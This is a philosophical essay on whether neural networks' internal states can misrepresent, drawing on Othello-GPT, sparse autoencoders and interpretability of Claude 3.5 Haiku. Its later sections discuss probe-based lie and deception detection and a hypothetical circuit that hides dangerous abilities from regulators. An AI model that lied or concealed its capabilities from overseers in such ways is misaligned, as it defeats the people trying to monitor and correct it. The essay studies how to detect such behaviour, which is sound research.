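Planting a state is still useful as a check. If the planted state had no effect on the network's output, it would be hard to attribute any of the network's own mistakes to that state. Harding's test gives stronger evidence because it begins with a mistake the network made without intervention. But a successful repair shows only where researchers can fix a mistake, which need not be where it arose. Suppose the detector correctly represents large animals, and a later layer should check for horns but fails to. Switching off the detector would stop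 the network from outputting "horse" for a cow, but it would do so by making the detector wrong about the cow.

### Three levels, and misuse

*Use and usability* distinguishes three ways researchers talk about representation. At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. At Level 3, the system must actually use it. The levels suit different research projects, and the higher ones aren't meant to be more correct.

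There is no misrepresentation at Level 1, for the same reasons that correlation is a poor guide to error. One of the two ways it can enter at Level 2 is through the task. People often see faces in electrical outlets, and we can imagine that a face-sensitive brain area responds to outlets exactly as it does to faces. If we judge only by the information the response carries, it represents "face or face-like object". But if we assume that the area's task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation.

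The format of a representation can also lead to misrepresentation. The brain's responses to faces and outlets may differ, but in a way that a simple decoder can't use. If the system has nothing better than a linear decoder, it will classify some outlets as faces, and we can call those cases misrepresentations. Both routes to misrepresentation depend on the researcher's assumptions about the task or the decoder, and *Use and usability* acknowledges that Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about them.

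At Level 3, researchers begin with an actual failure and look for the state that caused it. If a robot's hand closes where there is no object, they look for a state that affected the arm as if one were there. This resembles Harding's approach, but *Use and usability* adds another possibility, misuse. When somebody puts on prism glasses, their visual system may still contain all the information needed to locate an object, in a usable format, but they reach to one side because of how this information guides the arm.

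The horse network could fail in the same way. Suppose the detector's activation is between 0.9 and 1 for horses and between 0.6 and 0.7 for cows at night, and the later layers treat anything above 0.5 as a horse. A threshold of 0.8 would give the right answer for all ten cows. The detector distinguishes the two animals, so it is at least as natural to attribute the error to the later layers as to say that the detector misrepresented the cows.

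### What each explanation predicts

Suppose researchers observe what they take to be a network's horse detector firing for a cow at night. The detector may be wrong, its content may be broader than "horse", or the researchers' tool may be picking up something other than the state the network uses. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| | How later layers treat the cow | The same cow in good light | A different measuring method |
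|---|---|---|---|
| The detector is wrong | As a horse, and switching the detector off corrects this | The detector stops firing | Also finds the firing |
| The content is broader | As something that horses and these cows share, such as a large animal | It keeps firing if the content is "large animal", but stops if it is "horse or cow at night" | Also finds the firing |
| The tool is off | Much the same whether or not researchers remove what the tool measured | The reading stops if the tool was responding to darkness | Finds no firing |

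The best way to expose a faulty measuring tool is to use a different method that doesn't share its fault. Two probes trained on the same labelled images, for example, might both have learned to respond to darkness. Testing the detector in better light can rule out "large animal" as its content, because a detector for large animals should fire for cows at noon. But this test can't separate "horse" from "horse or cow at night", since the detector should stop firing for cows in either case.

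We could tell those two contents apart only by how later layers process the cow, as in the torch test that a commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposed. This requires later layers that use the state in several ways, and a classifier that outputs only "horse" or "no horse" gives us too little to examine.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known experiments on these questions use Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

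They then trained probes to read whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the figure of about 27% for an untrained network. More complex probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. A researcher who had tried only linear probes might have thought the model was wrong about a fifth of the board, or that it did not represent the board at all.

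In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced the problem to the labels. The model represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Since the players alternate, a direction that means "mine" matches the black discs on one move and the white discs on the next. Relabelling the squares as mine, yours and empty raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75% to as much as 99.6%, so nearly all the apparent errors had come from probing for the wrong property.

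To check that the model used this board state, Nanda and colleagues edited it in 1,000 test positions. They flipped one disc by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the model's activations in every layer. They then counted the model's mistakes, which were any top choices that would be illegal on the altered board and any legal moves it left out. Flipping a disc reduced the average number of mistakes per position from 2.723 to 0.10, and erasing one instead reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

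This confirms that the model uses the board state and rules out some other accounts of what that state represents. Flipping one disc changes which moves are legal along several lines of the board, and the model's predictions changed accordingly, which we wouldn't expect if the state represented only whether one move was legal. However, the edits introduced errors by replacing a board state that normally matched the game with one that didn't, so they don't show whether a wrong board state explains the model's own illegal moves.

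To find that out, researchers would need a model that makes more mistakes. Li and colleagues trained one on championship games, and it chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time. Even their best probes misread 9.4% of its squares. Researchers could check whether an illegal move would have been legal on the board as the probe reads it, correct the misread squares, and see whether the model now chooses a legal move. If it did, this would apply Harding's test to a natural error in a setting where nobody disputes the correct board.

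Even then, some errors might not show up in the output. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe could read the whole board correctly with the earliest at which the model had the right set of legal moves. From about the thirtieth move of a game, the model often had the legal moves at the earlier layer. Editing its board representation still worked in end games, with an average of 0.112 mistakes, so they suspect that the model has more than one way of finding legal moves. If so, it could represent the board wrongly and still choose a legal move.

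Later researchers have mostly supported the claim that these models track the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the investigation with seven kinds of model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and reports evidence it describes as more direct. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the work since 2022 as showing that the model first updates its board state and then uses it to predict legal moves, although the end games suggest that this account is incomplete.

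A probe can also score well because the information it reads was already easy to get from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, say that a network has learned a model of the world only if no function as simple as the probe could read that model directly from the input. For example, simple statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough map of the relations between countries and capitals. In Othello, one could get much of the board right by recording who played where and ignoring every later flip. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses this board without flips as a baseline. A linear probe that classified squares as mine, theirs or empty reached an accuracy of 0.99, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The network's states therefore reflect the flips as well as the list of moves.

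### A familiar name

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes an internal state that seems to misfire without intervention. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a substitute network out of features that are easier to interpret and tracing how these features affect one another. They found that features that make the model decline to answer are active by default when a user asks a question. If the model knows the name in the question, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the refusal. When asked about an invented person called Michael Batkin, the model said that it didn't know. When the researchers switched on features for a known answer, it made up an answer.

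They also asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper he didn't write. Their explanation is that the model recognised his name, which suppressed the refusal, but couldn't recall any of his papers.

Whether this was a misrepresentation depends on what the features mean. If they mean "this is a familiar name", they were correct about Karpathy, and the fault lies in how later parts of the model use them. If they mean "I can answer this question", they were wrong. The experiment with Michael Batkin can't settle which they mean, because the researchers induced a state that would have been false on either reading. It does make it less likely that the finding came from a faulty tool, since they changed the original model and not just the substitute, but it can't show that they labeled the features correctly.

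Researchers could ask the model many questions about the same people, some that it can answer and some that it can't. If the features are equally active for both, they probably represent familiar names, and the model is misusing them. If they are normally more active for questions the model can answer, it would be more reasonable to treat their activity in the Karpathy case as an error. Some features may also track the name and others the answer.

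### Features that go missing

Many researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct each vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Training penalises it for using more directions than it needs. Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that this penalty can create apparent errors. One feature seemed to fire for words beginning with S, but it didn't fire for "short". A linear probe could still read the first letter from the model's activations. The autoencoder had a separate feature for "short", which encoded the first letter in place of the S feature.

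Suppose that 20 of the 100 horses in our images are ponies. An autoencoder could use a horse feature for all 100 and a pony feature for the 20, which makes 120 activations. It could also build the horse direction into the pony feature and switch the horse feature off for ponies. This reproduces the same vectors with 100 activations, so the penalty is smaller. A researcher would then see a horse detector that misses every pony, even though the network recognises them as horses.

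Absorption therefore gives us a reason to check missed cases with another method before calling them errors. If a probe still finds "horse" in the network's state for ponies, and the later layers still process them as horses, the miss comes from the tool rather than the network. Absorption makes features fire too rarely, so it doesn't explain why the horse detector also fires for cows at night.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault that could explain extra firings. A small network is trained to report two features of its input. One is easy, because a weighted sum is enough to compute it, and the other is hard. The network learns to report both perfectly, even for inputs that weren't in its training data. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variation in activity and the hard one for only about 5%.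 Even the units that carry information about the hard feature tend to respond more to the easy one.

This happens partly because networks tend to learn easy features first. When researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. A hard feature can also have several encodings, so the activity that carries it is spread more thinly.

Many common tools use variation as a measure of importance. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions along which activity varies most. In this network, those directions separate the inputs clearly by the easy feature but barely by the hard one. Comparing networks by how they arrange the same inputs can mislead in the same way. A network that computes both features looks very similar to one that computes only the easy feature, and very different from one that computes only the hard feature.

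"Dark shape with four legs" may be an easy feature of our images, while whatever distinguishes a horse from a cow at night is a hard one. A researcher looking for the strongest direction would find the dark shape, call it the horse detector, and count ten errors. The network might still distinguish the cows by much weaker activity and give the right answer. So a strong, clear signal doesn't show that the tool has found the state that matters, and researchers need to check the downstream effects. The example doesn't tell us what any particular detector represents.

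### A detector for which misses are costly

Some of the difficulty comes from working with networks whose world we don't fully know. In a toy experiment, researchers could control the world, the penalties for errors and the information that reaches the network. *Use and usability* mentions animals that benefit from being too ready to represent a predator as nearby, because running from nothing harms them much less than failing to run from a real predator. A network could learn a similar bias, and researchers could then check whether the bias is in its representation or in how it uses that representation.

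Suppose that a horse is present in 100 of 1,000 trials. The network receives a single noisy reading x, which averages 2 when there is a horse and 0 when there isn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. It then either sounds an alarm or stays silent. A miss costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1. Given the reading, the odds that there is a horse are

(1/9) × e^(2x − 2).

Sounding the alarm is worthwhile whenever these odds are above 1 to 9, which happens when x is above 1. A well-trained network should then sound the alarm for about 84 of the 100 horses and in about 143 of the 900 trials without a horse. Most of its alarms are false, but it can't reduce its expected loss by sounding fewer.

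The researchers train one version in which the internal state between the earlier and later layers can take any value, and another in which it can only be on or off. With enough training, both versions should sound the alarm in the same trials, so we can't tell them apart by their behaviour. The researchers then freeze the earlier layers and retrain the later ones with a penalty of 1 for each miss or false alarm. It is now best to sound the alarm only when a horse is more likely than not, which requires a reading above about 2.1.

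| | State can take any value | State is on or off |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms before the costs change | 227, of which 84 are for horses | 227, of which 84 are for horses |
| Alarms after retraining the later layers | 62, of which 46 are for horses | None |
| Where the bias was | In the later layers' threshold | In the state itself |

If the state can take any value, it can preserve the strength of the evidence, and the later layers only have to raise their threshold. In that case, the original false alarms came from a cautious response to an accurate estimate, and we need not say that the state misrepresented anything. If the state can only be on or off, that information is lost. Only 37% of the trials with the state on contain a horse, so the later layers do best to ignore the state once misses and false alarms are equally bad. Intermediate results are also possible, because a network that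 can use any value may still learn to compress readings it never needed to distinguish.

The experiment can also deliberately reproduce a faulty tool. Suppose researchers train a probe to detect whether there is a horse, and count all its mistakes equally. In the version whose state can take any value, the probe will output "horse" only for readings above about 2.1. In about 165 trials, the alarm will sound while the probe outputs "no horse", because the probe and the network apply different thresholds to the same estimate. Researchers could easily misreport these trials as cases where the network represents that there is no horse but sounds the alarm anyway.

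The version with the on-off state is the better candidate for a real error. Harding's test supports this, since switching the state off in the 143 false-alarm trials would reduce the total penalty by 143. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao's functional account of signals supports it too. Always sounding the alarm and never sounding it both carry an average penalty of 0.9 per trial. When the state is on, the network does better than this only if there is a horse. The state's functional content is therefore "horse", although that content is false more often than not when the state is on. The account also requires an equilibrium, and this network is at one because the noise prevents any on-off state from doing better.

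Someone could still insist that the on-off state means "there is at least a 10% chance of a horse" or "the reading is above 1", both of which are true whenever the state is on. The false alarms come from random noise, so those trials have nothing else in common, and there is no equivalent of "cow at night" to add to the content. If the network were given a second, clearer reading and could update the state, the state switching off would count against "the first reading was above 1". It wouldn't count against "at least a 10% chance", because the clearer reading also changes the chance.

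Researchers could also train a new on-off network that is penalized equally for misses and false alarms from the start. Its state should come on only for readings above about 2.1. If the content is "horse", both networks represent the same thing, but the new one needs a higher reading to do so. If the content is that the chance of a horse is at least some minimum, that minimum is 10% in the original network and 50% in the new one, and neither state is ever wrong. Both descriptions agree about every activation and output, so no further intervention on these networks will decide between them.

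## Whether interpretability needs a notion of misrepresentation

People who study networks usually have practical aims, such as finding out why a classifier fails or whether a chatbot is lying, so they may wonder whether they need to settle disputes like the one over what the on-off alarm state represents.

### One meaning with mistakes, or several meanings

John Wentworth and Steve Petersen think interpretability researchers need a notion of error. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Wentworth imagines a network that removes noise from pictures and has an internal state for horses. A noisy picture of a cow at night activates this state, and the network cleans up the picture as if it showed a horse. A researcher who only checks what the state correlates with will find that it responds to both horses and some cows, so it will look "polysemantic", meaning that it responds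 to several unrelated things. But the state may mean only "horse", and its response to the cow may be an error.

The diagnosis affects what the researcher does next. Researchers often respond to a polysemantic state by looking for finer features, for instance by training a sparse autoencoder with more directions, until horses have one feature and cows at night have another. If the network's later layers treat the two animals alike, this split adds a distinction the network doesn't use and hides the mistake. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, such splits arise easily because the number and grain of the features an autoencoder finds depend on the experimenter's choices, and researchers have no principled way to decide between the results.

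One commenter on the dialogue doubts that networks contain horse detectors, because training rewards the whole network and not its components. A network could recognise objects perfectly with components like "horse or night cow or submarine" if it had enough of them. For example, if one state fires for horses and night cows and another fires for horses and submarines, a later layer can find the horses by checking that both have fired. Neither state misrepresents the cow, and a researcher who called the first one a faulty horse detector would have misunderstood the network. But a researcher could also make the opposite mistake and take a faulty horse detector for a state that correctly represents "horse or night cow", so researchers still need to tell the two cases apart.

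### What the robot was trying to do

Petersen expects the same difficulty in reading a network's goals from its internal states, which is one of the main hopes of AI alignment researchers. He distinguishes belief-like representations, which are supposed to fit how the world is, from desire-like ones, which concern how the system would like the world to be. Correlation seems even less helpful for interpreting desire-like representations. Suppose a robot's goal is to get all the horses into the stable. The internal state for this goal would probably be most active while the horses were still in the field, so a researcher who looked for its best correlate might label it "horses in the field".

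Suppose the robot brings in a cow. It may have the goal of bringing in horses and have mistaken the cow for a horse, or it may have the goal of bringing in large animals and have correctly recognised the cow as one. If there were only horses in the field during training, both explanations fit everything the robot has done so far. The repair is a better camera in the first case and a different goal in the second. A researcher whose theory doesn't allow internal states to be wrong has to choose the second explanation, and will report an unwanted goal even if the robot only mistook the cow for a horse.

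Zina Ward and Nicholas Shea discuss related questions in the special issue that Sprevak and Fallon introduce. Ward argues that a command-like state is a representation, and not just a trigger, when it brings about its outcome in a way that doesn't depend on any one behaviour. If someone shuts the gate and the robot goes round by the road, its state passes this test. Shea argues that an agent's representations have to be coherent in some sense, so perhaps we should attribute them together and not one at a time. This seems right for the robot, because we can't decide what it was trying to do without also deciding what it took the cow to be.

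### Lies, honest mistakes and accidental truths

The practical case for a notion of misrepresentation is strongest in lie detection. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, philosophers usually define lying as making a false statement to someone without believing it, and deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. By these definitions, whether a model has lied depends partly on what it believes, or on some internal state that functions like a belief.

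Suppose a model receives a picture of an animal in a field and outputs "It's a horse". The table shows the four possible combinations of what the animal is and what the model's internal state represents. It also shows what would happen if researchers raised an alarm whenever the output disagreed with a probe's reading.

| Animal in the field | Animal the state represents | What the output is | Alarm from a probe that tracks the truth | Alarm from a probe that tracks the state |
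|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | Horse | Honest and true | No | No |
| Cow | Horse | An honest mistake | Yes | No |
| Cow | Cow | A lie, if the model is asserting it | Yes | Yes |
| Horse | Cow | True by accident | No | Yes |

Four more combinations, in which the output is "It's a cow", mirror these. In the last row the model does what a liar does, but the output happens to be true. A developer would presumably want to know about this case as much as about the lie.

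In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell, and separately Burns and colleagues, presented evidence that probes could use a language model's activations to classify statements in its input as true or false. Azaria and Mitchell described their project as extracting the model's "internal belief", and called their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. But a probe trained on statements that people have labelled true or false learns to predict those labels, so it detects what the model takes to be true only if the model is right about the statements.

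Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. Its internal state is wrong about 50 of them, which it answers honestly, and it lies about another 20. A probe that tracked the truth would flag all 70 answers, including the 50 honest mistakes, while a probe that tracked the model's internal state would flag only the 20 lies. But measured against the true answers, the first probe would score 100% and the second 95%, so researchers who chose the higher-scoring probe would choose the worse lie detector. Testing only facts that the model certainly represents correctly wouldn't help them choose, because both probes would give identical readings.

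A probe might also track what people usually say, because these systems learn from texts and photographs that people made, as *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, notes. Researchers can check for this by testing statements that most people get wrong. But if the model's state agrees with the popular mistake, they can't tell from the probe's score whether the state is wrong about the world or right about popular opinion, which is the same question they face with the flat Earth.

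The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann published an influential criticism of the early probes in 2024. They found that existing probes generalised poorly to new statements. They also argued that a state carrying information about truth is a belief only if the system uses it in a way that causes behaviour appropriate to its content. Marks and Tegmark (2024) responded by building new datasets and intervening on the states they had found, to check that these affected the model's outputs in the right way.

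The next year, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the state should mostly be right, fit together with the model's other belief-like states, work the same way across different subjects, and guide the model's behavior. The more fully a representation meets these standards, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. A state that is wrong about 50 questions in 1,000 could still meet the accuracy standard. The other three standards give researchers some grounds for treating those 50 cases as false beliefs rather than as evidence that the state has a different content.

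More recent work looks for deception directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* cites a 2025 study of linear probes for this purpose by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. A deception probe has the same problem as a truth probe if its training examples contrast lies only with honest true answers. Every lie is then also false, so the probe could score perfectly by detecting falsehood. A fair test has to include honest mistakes, and to include them, researchers must first identify cases in which the model's internal state is wrong.

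### Describing only what a state does

A commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue replies that interpretability is about what a part of a network does, not what it is for. On this view, no single interpretation of a state is the right one, and researchers only have to account for the model's behaviour. An alignment researcher doesn't need to know whether a state sometimes misrepresents or has a broader meaning if both would lead to the same actions. Another commenter suggests that calling a feature "about the Golden Gate Bridge" is shorthand for predictions about what researchers would observe, for instance if they switched the feature off and asked a question whose answer was the bridge.

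We could describe the horse detector by listing the 110 images that activate it and noting that switching it off changes the network's output. If we added its response to every other possible image, we could predict everything the network did without using the word "wrong".

The neuroscientist John Krakauer and the philosopher William Ramsey defend a similar view of the brain. Sprevak and Fallon report their argument that neuroscientists overstate what they gain by calling neural states representations, because treating the states as "causal mediators", or links between a stimulus and a response, would explain and predict equally well. They would want stronger evidence before calling a state a representation, such as evidence of how higher-level operations use it. Krakauer accepts that people have mental representations. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*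 (Middlebrooks, 2025), a podcast discussion, he says that neuroscientists came to use the same word for neural activity that merely carries information, and that such activity has nothing to do with the rich representations that diseases like Alzheimer's destroy.

If the horse detector is only a causal mediator, it can't be wrong about the cow. The cow caused it to fire and the firing caused the output, just as with a horse. But this description already picks out the animal, rather than the light or the pixels, as the cause. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that talk of representation lets neuroscientists focus on distant causes, such as faces, and ignore the links in between. *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism* adds that explanations of intelligent behaviour have to focus on distant things because the same thing can affect a system through many causal chains.

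This is a good reason to mention animals when we explain what the detector does, but not yet a reason to mention errors. We could say that it detects "horse or cow at night", which describes animals rather than pixels but doesn't count its response to a cow at night as an error. Krakauer and Ramsey could therefore accept the point about distant causes and still deny that the detector misrepresents anything.

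Andrew Richmond keeps the word "misrepresentation" but does without a theory of what it refers to. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, he argues that philosophers have been too quick to ask what representation is, when they wanted to know how the notion helps scientists explain things. He answers that it lets scientists use the structure of one domain as a model of another. For example, people who study the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device that calculated the positions of heavenly bodies, describe a pin and slot in it as representing a feature of the moon's motion. This description suggests a model of how the part moves, whether or not the part "really" represents the moon. Likewise, when neuroscientists say that a brain area represents faces, they use the relation between an object's visible features and its being a face as a model of what the area does.

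Such a model fits imperfectly, because the area sometimes responds to things that aren't faces. Richmond thinks scientists call these responses misrepresentations to mark them as departures from the pattern they mainly want to explain, much as mineralogists call a crystal imperfect if it doesn't match the ideal form. Scientists can often ignore these departures, but if one is interesting, as when people see faces in electrical outlets, they can include it in the model instead. The choice isn't arbitrary, since some models fit better with the rest of the science or require less idealisation. On this account, we can model the horse detector with the rule "fire for horses", which is right for 990 of the 1,000 images, and set the ten cows aside as errors. If we want to understand the responses to the cows, we can use a more detailed rule.

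Like Egan's account, Richmond's makes content depend on what scientists want to explain. It seems to describe much interpretability research accurately, but it fits safety work less well. A neuroscientist can often dismiss rare departures because the explanation is about how people usually recognise faces. A developer looking for deception is interested in the rare departures. Richmond would allow the developer to model them, but the developer also wants to know whether a false answer came from a false internal state. If calling a state false only means that it departs from the pattern of interest, whether the answer came from one depends on which pattern the developer had in mind.

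### Kieval and the users of a network

The philosopher Phillip Kieval may seem to reject representation in neural networks more thoroughly, since the subtitle of his 2025 chapter *Representation Learning without Representationalism* describes a non-representational account of deep learning models in scientific practice. *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* gives his reasons for doubting that a standard, general-purpose network represents the phenomenon it makes predictions about. Scientists who use an ordinary model share conventions for interpreting its parts as features of the world, and they reason about the world by examining those parts. They have no such conventions for a general-purpose network and don't need any, because they just use its predictions. He thinks this can change if they build background knowledge of the subject into the network's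 design.

This gives little reason to doubt that representations inside a network can misrepresent, because Kieval is asking whether a network can represent something *for scientists*. He argues that probes and interventions are "directed at the wrong target" because they explain the model's activity and not necessarily the world. That may be a serious limitation for someone who uses a network to learn about horses, but interpretability researchers want to explain the model's activity. Kieval even says that the network itself is the user of the representations it learns, which leaves open whether they can be wrong for the network.

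### What neuroscientists say about a stray response

If a science of internal states needed a notion of error, we might expect neuroscientists to use one. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), Luis Favela and Edouard Machery tested how researchers use the concept of representation. They sent more than 14,000 emails to researchers and advertised the survey online, and 736 people completed it. Participants read about experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures. They then rated six descriptions of the response, including that it represented the picture, carried information about it, or processed it, on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree").

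A very large majority of respondents agreed that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists considered a particular response, such as a neuron's activity when a person looked at faces, they on average neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented the faces. They were more willing to say that the brain responded to the faces or processed them. Answers about representation clustered around the middle of the scale, so the neutral average didn't come from two confident groups with opposite views. The answers were similar whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole brain area.

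In Favela and Machery's study on misrepresentation, a brain area that responds to faces also responded once to a house. They predicted that scientists would be willing to call this a misrepresentation, but on average, neuroscientists and psychologists leaned toward disagreeing. Philosophers were less reluctant. Favela and Machery suggest that these scientists may not distinguish representations from natural signs, such as smoke, which can't misrepresent anything.

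The result can be read in other ways. Someone unsure whether the area represents faces can hardly be confident that it misrepresents a house. A single stray response might also be noise, and participants weren't told what the rest of the brain did with it. In the podcast discussion, Middlebrooks summarises the philosopher Rosa Cao as objecting that scientists use the word confidently in various ways that the survey didn't capture. In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) argues that it is premature to conclude that the concept has no legitimate role just because it doesn't neatly divide neural activity into representations and everything else.

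Favela and Machery have since described three possible responses to an unclear concept. Scientists could make it more precise, stop using it (Favela's preference), or try to understand why it has been useful. Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Devin Gouvêa defend the last approach. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, they argue that vagueness about what neural representation involves gives neuroscientists a range of options when they build theories, and that philosophers shouldn't settle on one exact notion before anyone knows what the finished explanations will look like. Favela similarly suggests that the looseness of the word "gene" may have helped molecular and behavioural biologists talk to one another.

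Vagueness probably helps while researchers are still looking for interesting states, but it becomes a problem when other people rely on the results. Suppose a laboratory reports that its probe found no difference between what a model said and what it believed. A regulator would need to know whether the probe would miss a model that told the truth by accident, or would flag an honest mistake. The laboratory can't answer without saying what would make the model's internal state wrong.

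### Where the developers' standard is enough

Researchers might need a standard of error, so that they can call an internal state wrong. They might also need that standard to be independent of communicative use, meaning that it doesn't come from what developers, users or anybody else expect of the network. The argument so far has not distinguished these needs. A researcher could need a standard of error without needing an independent one, since developers usually know what they want a network to do. Whether the developers' standard is enough depends on the task.

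A background standard for what a classifier should be classifying is enough for debugging it. The stud farm wants an alarm for horses, so it counts the ten cows as errors. Its engineers can then look for changes that remove those errors. They might retrain the detector, or leave it alone and make a later layer check for horns. It doesn't matter to the farm which of the two was originally at fault, as long as the repair works and doesn't cause new errors. Petersen agrees that we can speak of misrepresentation in a simple classifier only because we have such a standard.

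Developers can use their own standard to judge that an output is false, but to explain a hallucination they also need to find its cause. Suppose a model says that a bridge opened in 1932, when it actually opened in 1937. The model may have learned the wrong date. It may have the right date but fail to retrieve it for this question. Or it may have no date and produce a plausible one because it recognised the name, as with the known-entity features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers could ask the model how old the bridge was in 1950 and whether it is older than another bridge. If the answers all fit 1932, and changing one internal state corrects them together, it is natural to say that the state had the wrong date.

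To say this, the developers still rely on their own knowledge of when the bridge opened. They also need to know that the state works as a date for this bridge, which they learn from how the model uses it, not from what they want the model to do. But they don't need to settle whether the state is about the bridge or about what people write about it. If most texts give the correct year, 1937, the state is wrong on both readings and the repair is the same. The state can be wrong on one reading and right on the other only if most texts give the wrong year. The developers can then still call the answer false, but they can't say whether the model has a false belief about the bridge or a true one about the texts.

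The developers' standard is not enough to detect a lie. They may know that the animal is a cow, but this doesn't tell them whether a model that said "horse" was lying or mistaken. Applying their standard to the internal state doesn't help either. If they decide that the state *should* represent horses, they can call it wrong when it fires for a cow, but a lie detector has to establish what the state *does* represent.

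We can judge what a state represents by looking at what else it does. Suppose a model that runs sales for a farm tells a buyer that an animal is a horse, but orders cattle feed for it and books the vet who treats cows. If the same state underlies the orders and the bookings, and changing it changes both, there is good evidence that it represents the animal as a cow. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone having agreed to treat the state that way. A defender of the communicative view could suggest instead that the state's content is determined by what the model would say if it were sincere. This would tie the state to public language, in which "horse" already has a meaning. But looking at what else the state does is better, because the defender's approach requires us to know when the model is sincere, which the lie detector was supposed to tell us.

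Communicative norms still matter to lying, because they give the *statement* its meaning and make it an assertion. A model that writes a story about a horse while its internal state represents a cow isn't lying. A mismatch can also be harmless, or even desirable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* describes three hypothetical circuits. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis and sends a person with chest pain to emergency care. All three conceal information, but developers should remove only the first. Once developers know what each circuit does, they need their own standard to decide which to remove.

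One could define deception more weakly, without referring to internal states. Some philosophers would count a model as deceptive if it persistently gives misleading answers that users predictably misinterpret. This definition may be adequate for deciding whether a product should be sold. But researchers turned to probes hoping to detect deception that doesn't yet show in a model's behaviour, which this definition would not allow.

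Identifying a network's goal is the hardest case for the developers' standard. Developers know what goal they tried to give the network, and they want to find out whether it has a different one. If they used their own intentions to interpret its internal states, they would count every departure from the intended goal as a failed attempt to achieve it. They would always interpret the robot that brings in a cow as trying to fetch a horse and making a mistake, even if it repeatedly fetched cows in broad daylight.

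The commenter who wants interpretability researchers to describe only what a state does can reply that the daylight test is enough. If the robot leaves a clearly visible cow in the field, we should expect better lighting to solve the problem, and if it fetches the cow, we shouldn't. Both predictions are about behaviour, and we could make them without mentioning goals or errors. This is a fair reply wherever developers can run the test. But they can't test a network in every situation it will meet, so they need a way to choose tests and to predict what the network will do in untested situations. The hypothesis that the robot wants horses and sees badly at night covers many situations, including ones with sheep, fog and a broken camera. Developers can't state this hypothesis without allowing that one of the robot's internal states can be wrong about what is in the field.
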